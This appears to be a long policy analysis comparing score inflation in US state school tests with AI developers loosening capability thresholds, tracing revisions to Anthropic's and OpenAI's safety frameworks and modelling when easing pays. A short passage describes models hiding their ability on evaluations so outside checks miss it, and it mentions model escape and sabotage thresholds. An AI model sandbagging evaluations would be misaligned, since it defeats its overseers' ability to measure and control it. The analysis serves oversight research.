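Klein and colleagues used standard deviations because changes in pass rates can mislead. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) point out in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* that comparisons of pass rates often mix up the trend with the choice of cut score. If every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the pass rate rises by four percentage points where half the pupils were passing, but by less than two where 90% were.

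The main objection is that NAEP tests different things. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued that Texas pupils would naturally improve more on a test aligned with the Texas curriculum than on a generic one. If so, the extra gains could be real learning that NAEP was not designed to measure. Klein and colleagues had anticipated this and reasonably asked how different "reading" and "math" could be in Texas from the rest of the country. But they had not compared the two tests' content in detail, so the objection still has some force for Texas.

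This argument is much weaker for Kentucky, where the legislature had required the state test to reflect NAEP's frameworks. Koretz also told Education Week (2008) that close alignment with the standards does not prevent score inflation, because teachers can still neglect other material that matters. An employer near Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia expects the same mathematics from all of them, whatever each jurisdiction's standards contain. Gains that disappear on a test written by someone else are of little use to that employer.

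*Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes inflated scores to lax test security rather than to the stakes attached to a test. Pupils who had seen the questions beforehand would do better on the state test than on NAEP, just as coached pupils would, so comparing the two tests cannot show which explanation is right. Some gains made under pressure are real, however. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, cite two national studies which found that the No Child Left Behind Act raised elementary mathematics scores on NAEP itself. In one, the increase was around a quarter of a standard deviation.

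Kentucky is an extreme case, but state tests often show better trends than NAEP. In a study of 40 states whose tests stayed comparable between 2007 and 2009, NCES found that the state trend was significantly better than NAEP's in 17 to 22 states, depending on the subject and grade. Reardon and colleagues found that state scores outpaced NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024. The gap in the invented state is 0.21, about four times as large. Score inflation alone could produce a gap that large, as it apparently did in Kentucky, but a change in the cut score or the test is worth checking for first.

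### Judging one case under both rules

The other method needs no common scale. An investigator applies the old rule and then the new rule to the same case and sees whether the verdict changes. For a school test, the investigator can simply mark the same answer sheets against both cut scores. Oklahoma's internal figures for 2024 came from applying the old scoring to that year's results. Since the pupils and their answers were the same under both rules, neither better teaching nor coaching could explain the difference.

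The same feature that lets this method isolate a change of rule prevents it from detecting any other kind of easing, such as score inflation. If pupils learn to predict the questions while the rule stays the same, the old and new rules are identical and so are the verdicts. Linking can detect that kind of easing but cannot identify its cause.

The comparison has to cover the whole procedure that leads to a verdict, not just the pass mark. Suppose an AI developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold if it solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and later cuts the number of attempts allowed at each task from ten to one. A model that solves 24 tasks with ten attempts at each but only 14 with one would cross the threshold under the old rule and not under the new one, even though the pass mark is the same. If a developer has changed several things at once, the investigator can swap them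 one at a time to find out which one altered the verdict.

A single case can also miss a real change. Raising a threshold from 50 to 60, for example, doesn't change the verdict on a model that scores 40 or 70. Matching verdicts from before and after are therefore weak evidence that the threshold stayed the same, unless some cases are close to it. If no real model is close, investigators could write descriptions of imaginary models that are.

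When a threshold depends on a word such as "significantly", careful readers may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. One way to test whether new wording has moved the bar is to give the same evidence to several independent readers, some with the old wording and some with the new, without telling them which version they have or what the developer decided. The amount of disagreement among readers of the same wording shows how much of the difference between the two groups could be chance. If six in ten readers of the old wording think a model has crossed the threshold, and five in ten readers of the new wording do, that difference is too small for a small panel to show that the bar has moved.

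### What each method would need for AI

To place a developer's capability threshold on an independent scale, as NAEP does for state proficiency standards, an outside body would need its own tasks. It would give the same set of models both its tasks and the developer's test. It would then calculate the share of models that reached the developer's alarm score, the score at which the developer suspects a model has crossed the threshold, and find the score on its own tasks that the same share exceeded. If the developer eased the threshold, this matching score would be higher than before.

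In one respect, a moved bar is easier to detect in AI than in schools, because a stored model doesn't change. Schools test different children each year, so a change in the pass rate can reflect real learning, a moved bar or both. If the outside body runs the same stored models through the old and new versions of a developer's test, improvement in the models can't explain any difference in the results.

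The small number of models is a bigger difficulty. In a set of 20, each model accounts for five percentage points, and models from the same company resemble one another, as pupils in the same school do. Linking also requires an alarm score, so it can't be used with a threshold defined only in words. The models would need the same number of attempts and the same supporting software each time, because changing either can affect a result as much as changing the threshold.

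The outside tasks would have to stay fixed, beyond the developer's control and out of training data. If models had trained on them, their scores would rise without any gain in ability. The developer's alarm score would then correspond to a higher score on those tasks, and the developer would seem to have loosened a threshold it hadn't changed.

The tasks would also have to include some that the best models still fail. Once several models get full marks on an outside test, as Astra did on ExploitBench, their scores no longer distinguish them, and a developer could raise its threshold anywhere above that level without the change showing on the scale. Texas had a mild version of this problem. In a sample of 20 schools that Klein and colleagues studied, 9% of pupils got at least 95% of the state's mathematics questions right, so the test could not measure how much further ahead some of them were.

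No fixed set of tasks will stay hard for long at the current rate of progress. NAEP's administrators had a milder version of this problem when they introduced a new reading framework in 2009, and they ran special analyses to check that the new results were comparable with the old. The body in charge of the AI tasks could make a similar check by adding harder tasks well before models can solve all the old ones, and giving both sets to the same models for a time.

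Even a good set of tasks would miss some problems. If models hid their ability only on the developer's test, or the developer drew out less of that ability than before, fewer models would reach the alarm score. That score would then map to a higher point, and outsiders would correctly detect an easing. If models hid their ability on both the developer's test and the common tasks, outsiders might detect nothing.

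Comparing the old and new rules would take less work, because it needs only a few models near the threshold and no outside scale. Investigators would need dated copies of both versions of the framework, including the rule for handling doubt, and working versions of the old tests with their original software and scoring. They would also need either the models themselves or full records of their results, including failed attempts. Developers hold most of this, so outsiders can usually compare only the published wording against the results the company chooses to release.

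Fixed tasks would be useful here too. If every new model passes a developer's old test and the developer replaces it with a harder one, some models that pass the old test will fail the new one, perhaps rightly. To check whether those models really have the ability the definition describes, investigators would need tasks that match that ability and that new models don't all pass.

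## Why might a developer's safety threshold come under the same pressure?

Checks like these are worth the trouble only if developers have a reason to ease their thresholds, and they have an obvious one. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold takes time and money, and the developer decides whether to declare it. The more time and money a crossing would require, the more the developer gains by concluding that its model falls just short.

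### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell described this kind of pressure in the 1970s, in what people now call Campbell's law. He wrote that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, private contractors were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what pupils knew and the teaching got worse.

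Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed fairly free of distortion. His law therefore describes a tendency. It also strictly applies to numbers, whereas most capability thresholds are written in words. But words offer little protection, because a developer that can decide what "significantly" means doesn't need to manipulate a score. A developer that wants to avoid crossing its own threshold may also search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities, and so know less about its models.

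### What Anthropic said about its own incentives

Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain why it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, a model that reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, says this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached such a threshold, which could have misled people about the risk.

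Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments. His account is useful because few insiders have described this pressure, but it also supported a change he had spent a year pushing for.

In its official announcement, Anthropic put more weight on other reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher safeguard standards alone. It could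 have defined those standards to be easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

Incentives sway a developer's judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous. A developer would have to lie to deny that a model has a dangerous ability if the evidence were plain, but when it is mixed, the developer only has to give the reassuring results a little more weight. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, describes a similar "incentive gradient", in which pressure to release quickly, national competition and the convenience of simple tests all favour quick evidence over deeper investigation, without anyone coordinating them.

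If burdensome consequences discourage developers from declaring that they have met a threshold, lighter ones should make declarations more likely. Anthropic's policy has since provided a rough test. One of its thresholds is AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. People at Anthropic had generally expected the old version of this threshold to require security against state-backed thieves, which might have meant a pause of years. Under the new policy, the company plans to keep records of critical development work, search them for threats, and carry out security research and alignment assessments. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by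 itself.

The timing fits the incentive argument, but it also fits other explanations. AI development at Anthropic had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) five days before the declaration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both the threshold and its consequences had also changed. Anthropic redefined the threshold in February, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update by August. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus.

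### When easing pays

The pressure to ease a threshold depends on how much a developer would lose by declaring a crossing, how much it would lose if caught easing the threshold, and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer would lose 100 units from the delay caused by declaring a crossing. Easing the threshold would avoid the delay, but the developer would lose 300 units in reputation if outsiders noticed. The expected loss from easing is 60 if the chance of being noticed is 20%, and 150 if the chance is 50%. Easing therefore leaves the developer better off only when the chance is below 100 ÷ 300, or about 33%.

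The stakes matter as much as the visibility. If being noticed still costs 300, the break-even point moves with the cost of the delay:

| Cost of declaring a crossing | Easing pays if the chance of being noticed is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 67% |
| 400 | Any chance, even certainty |

In the last row, the developer can relax its threshold publicly, accept the criticism and still be better off, so it has no need to hide anything.

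"Noticed" here means that outsiders see the change and conclude that it was made for convenience. If they have a 60% chance of seeing it but would accept the company's explanation half the time, the chance that the change is noticed is 30%. At that chance, the company again gains by easing the threshold when the delay costs 100. A plausible justification is therefore valuable to a developer whether or not it is true.

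The model leaves out any harm to the developer from releasing a dangerous AI system. If easing the threshold adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company 5,000, the expected cost of easing rises by 50. At a 20% chance of being noticed, that brings the total from 60 to 110, and easing no longer pays. If the same accident cost everyone else 100,000, their expected loss would be 1,000, but the company could ignore it.

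The model also assumes that the company is a single decision-maker that bears the long-term consequences of its choices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and a manager who expects to leave soon may be gone before the company's reputation suffers. On the other hand, easing the threshold may save less than it seems to, because if the next AI model crosses the eased threshold three months later, the developer has only postponed the cost.

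### How likely outsiders are to notice

The best evidence on visibility concerns changes to the published frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and checked whether a reader of the developer's own account would learn of each material change. For 64% of the changes, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment. Developers left out 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

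Hiding a change is harder than these figures suggest, because the new text is public and anyone can compare it with the old. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu also used an AI model for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

Changes to tests and verdicts are harder to see. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means competition can make such changes less likely to be noticed, as well as giving developers more to lose by delaying.

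### What competition adds

A developer that pauses can lose customers, staff and investors to one that carries on, whereas a state did not lose pupils to its neighbour by keeping a high cut score. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that commitments tend to erode because rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research measures something the company says it needs to survive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research.

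*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of this competition, in which firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide their resources between speed and safety. Adding firms in the model shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

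A shared danger can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance. Safety research improves at a fixed rate, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when the risk is low, and the leader slows down when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

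In a simple version of their model, profits grow by 20% a year if both firms advance at full speed, and by 10% if both slow to the pace of safety research. If the firms care only about profits, slowing down together is better for them only when racing carries a disaster risk of about 10% a year or more. The public has more to lose than the firms' profits, so it would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

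*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release too early to gain the advantage of going first, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played a race where unsafe moves were faster but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move just after their opponent made one, and there were signs that falling behind had a similar effect. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The researchers had planned only the test of risk in advance, so the other findings need confirming.

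None of this work includes a company that sets its own safety threshold. It helps explain why a delay might be expensive, but it doesn't show whether a developer would ease its threshold in response.

### Reasons to hold the line or declare early

Developers also have reasons not to ease their thresholds. Anthropic lost some trust when it rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, but they understood why people might doubt its new commitments.

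Staff can add to that pressure by leaving and speaking out. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said publicly that people building AI systems believed the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Customers press for both more and less caution, since they want a supplier that won't cause a scandal but complain when safety filters block legitimate work.

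Developers would suffer from a serious accident too. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought they would want to avoid the public and regulatory backlash from an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. Developers sometimes accept delays even when no accident has forced them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

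A developer may even gain from declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, because the declaration signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. This incentive is strongest when a crossing has few consequences. OpenAI, for instance, released Astra two days after declaring it Critical. But this incentive doesn't explain Anthropic's November declaration very well, since Zinner found no announcement of it outside the securities filing.

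### How far the comparison with schools holds

Developers have a more direct stake in the result than states did, because the Act's penalties fell first on schools. Unlike states, developers also decide what happens when a threshold is crossed, and most have kept the consequences mild. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether they commit to halting development when safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. A developer has little reason to loosen its threshold if the consequences are mild, and if they are harsh it can soften them instead, so anyone who watches only the thresholds may miss the change.

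Because there are few developers, each one is easier to watch, and mutual restraint may be easier too. But each company's example also influences the others more. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

States also knew much more about what they were measuring than AI developers did. Teachers had tested children's reading for generations before 2002, whereas developers wrote thresholds for abilities that nobody had tried to measure. A revised AI threshold is therefore less suspicious in itself than a lowered cut score, but a developer that wants a revision for other reasons can also use this inexperience to explain it.

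The comparison with states may well be misleading. Developers adopted their frameworks voluntarily, so a company that finds a commitment too burdensome can drop it openly, as Anthropic did, instead of distorting its judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers have also treated thresholds as crossed when they could have claimed doubt. Anthropic switched on stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its model needed them, and OpenAI treated Astra as Critical before it was sure. Even among the states, penalties did not reliably lead to lower standards.

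This is a strong argument against assuming that developers bend their verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that they feel no pressure to do so, because those crossings placed a fairly light burden on them. Anthropic said it could put the 2025 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and OpenAI paused training of the models it meant to release for only two weeks. When Anthropic faced higher thresholds that might have forced a long pause, it rewrote the policy before declaring that it had reached them. This fits the incentive argument, but a company that had honestly concluded that the old requirements were unworkable would do the same. A more telling case would be a developer whose own rules required it to stop for many months while its rivals carried on.

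## What have developers changed in their written thresholds?

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including the February 2026 rewrite. Most of the other revisions drew little attention, though two of them eased a rule less than two months before Anthropic released a model that the rule would have affected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that gives the company's reasons for most of the edits. The table lists the main edits.

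| Date | Old rule | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can replicate by itself needs stronger safeguards | It needs more testing | Eases |
| October 2024 | Tests leave a sixfold margin below each threshold | Informal estimates of future ability | Eases |
| October 2024 | Full testing every three months | Every six months | Eases |
| October 2024 | No threshold for AI research | A threshold for AI research | Tightens |
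| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level in advance | Review all thresholds when safeguards go up a level | Eases |
| March 2025 | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A threshold for it | Tightens |
| May 2025 | Security standard leaves out one narrow group of insiders | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Eases |
| February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations | Eases |
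| February 2026 | Two thresholds for AI research | Only the higher one | Eases |
| February 2026 | No regular report on overall risk | A report every three to six months | Tightens |
| April 2026 | AI fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | AI doubles the pace expected without it, or could replace all research staff | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replaces a scarce expert, for weapons as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Both |
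| July 2026 | AI doubles the pace expected without it | The pace must also be double the fastest sustained before AI helped | Eases |

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report, according to Zinner, so version 3.4 was probably still in force.

### The first rewrite

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards as soon as a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. From October 2024, the policy required only further testing and faster preparation for such a model. Anthropic explained that it had chosen this ability so that it would have some threshold in place while it worked out which threats mattered. It no longer thought the ability, at that level, called for the next set of safeguards.

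Anthropic cited no experiment, but other companies soon reached the same view. Google DeepMind dropped its own autonomy threshold in February 2025, and two months later OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of subjects for research. The three companies may have learned the same thing, or the later two may have found the threshold easier to drop once another company had. When Anthropic made its edit, its best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the company said none of its models had reached a potentially harmful threshold. The edit therefore looks more like learning than like an attempt to avoid a finding that a model had crossed the threshold.

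Under the sixfold buffer, Anthropic's tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even with six times its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic dropped the figure because nobody could predict ability precisely enough to justify it. It also admitted that it had never designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer.

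That reason would have applied whatever its models had scored, so this change also looks like learning. But Anthropic could have kept a cruder margin, such as acting once a model came within a set distance of a worrying score. The margin existed to cover growth in models' capabilities between rounds of testing, and Anthropic removed it in the same revision that doubled the maximum time allowed between rounds. It still kept a separate rule requiring new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

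Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This tightened the rule, since missing evidence no longer counted in the model's favour. It also made the policy harder for outsiders to check, because they had an argument to read rather than a named test to rerun.

The changelog doesn't mention at least one protection that was dropped. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of this revision, points out that the 2023 policy dealt with "containment", which covers both a model escaping and someone stealing it, while the 2024 version dealt only with security against theft. The change made little practical difference at the time because the old rules had barely required containment at the next safety level.

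### Two edits before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It was the first model to launch under ASL-3, the third of the company's numbered sets of safeguards. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called it the policy's first real test. Anthropic had revised the policy twice in the eight weeks before the release.

On 31 March, Anthropic announced that it would not keep a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had a model at the level below. The commitment would have required tests for ASL-4 by the time Opus 4 reached ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons, and split its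 AI research threshold into two levels.

The argument about neat groups is reasonable, and the two levels for AI research are consistent with it. But a company that reviews its thresholds after upgrading may have no tests ready for the next danger, and the old commitment was meant to prevent that gap. Anthropic didn't explain why it could not define the tests one threshold at a time.

The other edit, on 14 May, concerned theft by Anthropic's own staff. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for or under pressure from a foreign government. Eight days before the standard applied to Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

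A company that can keep out criminal hackers but could not stop one of its own senior engineers from copying a model would arguably fail the standard under the old wording but passes under the new one. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A prompt that defeats the filters would lead to that more readily than a theft would, and few employees could steal the model anyway.

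This argument may be correct, but nothing in it was new in May 2025, and Anthropic could have made it when it rewrote the security standard in October 2024. The May 2025 edit looks more like accommodation than any of Anthropic's other edits. An internal security assessment from that spring could weaken this interpretation if it showed that Anthropic already met the old standard.

### The commitment to pause

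Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable, so the company had to delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with the current split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, and put most of the demanding requirements among the recommendations.

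Anthropic justified the change with a collective-action argument, saying that the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others carry on, it argued, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

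The old commitment was never absolute. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. From October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Since the 2026 rewrite, it no longer needs to show that a rival has already behaved dangerously before it goes ahead without the industry-wide safeguards.

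This is accommodation, and Anthropic said so fairly openly. It argued that it could not sustain the old safeguards alone, not that they were unnecessary or that the dangers were smaller than it had thought.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties. It must publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself on those goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters that matched everything its bug-bounty participants could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was specific and the company had said it was only moderately confident of meeting it, so this is some evidence that public targets speed up safety work. But Anthropic is allowed to miss these targets, so they do not hold back a model the way the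 old commitment would have.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who accused Anthropic of breaking promises, objected mainly to the loss of the company's assurance that it would stop if it could not make a model safe. People had joined Anthropic, or trusted voluntary policies, partly because of that assurance.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023, partly to make developers build protections faster. A company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would have to build them quickly or pause training. By 2026 he thought some of the requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He thought the rewrite would reduce risk, including at other companies if they copied it. He denied that it was a response to dangerous current models or to a sudden loss of hope in regulation.

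In Anthropic's defence, it had called the policy a living document, amended it through its own published procedure and changed the rule before acting against it. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model in violation of the old commitment. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected stopping to hurt it. So people who had relied on the promise have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

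Williams and Freund thought it slightly better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They valued the risk reports and the roadmap, but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They thought that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

Anthropic's later behaviour complicates the criticism, because the company was willing to slow down alone, at least briefly. In April 2026 it added a line clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz concluded from its October prospectus that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But a month later Amodei announced the six-week training delay, and Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced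 AI models to improve safety*). Its policy required neither step, so the company can end both whenever it likes.

### A research threshold with four definitions

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic then removed the lower threshold and redefined the higher one as the ability to fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year.

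Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the old entry-level threshold. The model also falls below the new threshold, but it was close only to the old one. A slightly better model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does, but raised the overall pace of progress by only a fifth, would cross the old threshold and fall far below the new one.

If a model had crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to show that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company moved much of this requirement to a new threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A model can reach the new threshold without automating anyone's job, so the requirement may apply sooner. The change had little practical effect for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had already published a sabotage report on it.

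Anthropic did remove the threshold meant to give early warning of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Although Anthropic had just removed an earlier threshold, it wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add one that was easier to measure. The old threshold may have been too vague to keep, but Anthropic could have made it more precise, so this edit leans towards accommodation.

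In April, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic changed the definition again. Readers had pointed out that "doubling progress" could mean doubling what researchers get done or doubling the improvement in AI itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the second meaning. In its worked example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so AI improves ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years of improvement in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

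This is a high bar. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, they would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With computing power still growing threefold, total progress would be 27-fold instead of the usual ninefold. That is only one and a half times the normal pace, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. AI would therefore not have crossed the threshold under the April wording, though it would have under the February wording if that was taken to mean researchers' productivity.

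In other respects April's version is easier to trigger. It applies to acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and it can also be met if models could replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. It also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, instead of with the fixed period from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic called the edit a clarification, but the change of baseline turned out to matter.

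Suppose progress has been ninefold a year and would now slow to threefold without AI, perhaps because the easy discoveries are running out, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Without AI, a ninefold gain would take two years instead of one, so AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, even though progress is no faster than before. Under the April wording, that could count as crossing the threshold.

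In July Anthropic ruled this out. The pace must now also be double the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In the example, that means 81-fold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it could.

The next table applies each wording to four cases, assuming that progress in 2018–2024 was also ninefold a year.

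| Case | 2025, entry-level threshold | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| AI does all entry-level research; progress rises by a fifth | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| AI holds progress at ninefold when it would have slowed to threefold | Depends on the model | Not crossed | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
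| AI raises progress from ninefold to 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed, if further acceleration seems likely |

The July edit therefore eased the April rule and, on this point, returned to the February one. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI at a rising speed rather than a steady one. This reason doesn't depend on how any model scored.

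The edit still came at an awkward time. It took effect on 8 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just short of double.

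With a figure that close to 2, the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold is met. Outsiders cannot check whether the April wording would have given a different answer, because they would need Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. But if Anthropic changed the wording to avoid declaring the threshold met, it gained little, because it made that declaration under the July version four months later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had come to the same view from reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy. The July edit probably reflected what Anthropic had learned rather than an attempt to avoid a declaration.

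Anthropic made smaller changes at the same time. It must now disclose that it has made redactions, as it was already doing. It may also restrict the full risk report to about 200 employees, whereas all staff with ordinary clearance could read it before. This means fewer insiders can object, though Anthropic also has more secrets to protect as it grows.

### A weapons threshold that moved both ways

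The May 2026 edit changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a capable team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Now the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team can design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one. But the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

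It is hard to say whether the new threshold is stricter or looser than the old one, because a model could cross either without crossing the other. A model that halves the time an expert team needs to develop an exceptionally destructive weapon, but leaves the team still needing its specialist, would cross only the old threshold. A model that fully replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new one.

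Models will probably be able to help experts before they can replace them, so the edit is likely to delay when a model crosses the threshold for the most destructive weapons. In its changelog, Anthropic explains only that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern" and does not name a model that was close to the threshold. Public evidence is not enough to tell whether Anthropic made the change because it understood the threat better or to accommodate its models.

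Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more specific ones. Specific wording leaves a company less room to decide what "significantly" means. It can also make a threshold harder to reach, because each added detail may be another condition a model has to meet.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

In 2023 OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including persuasion. It could release a model only if the rating was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if the rating was High or lower. On 15 April 2025 it removed the Low and Medium levels and stopped tracking persuasion. It released o3 and o4-mini the next day.

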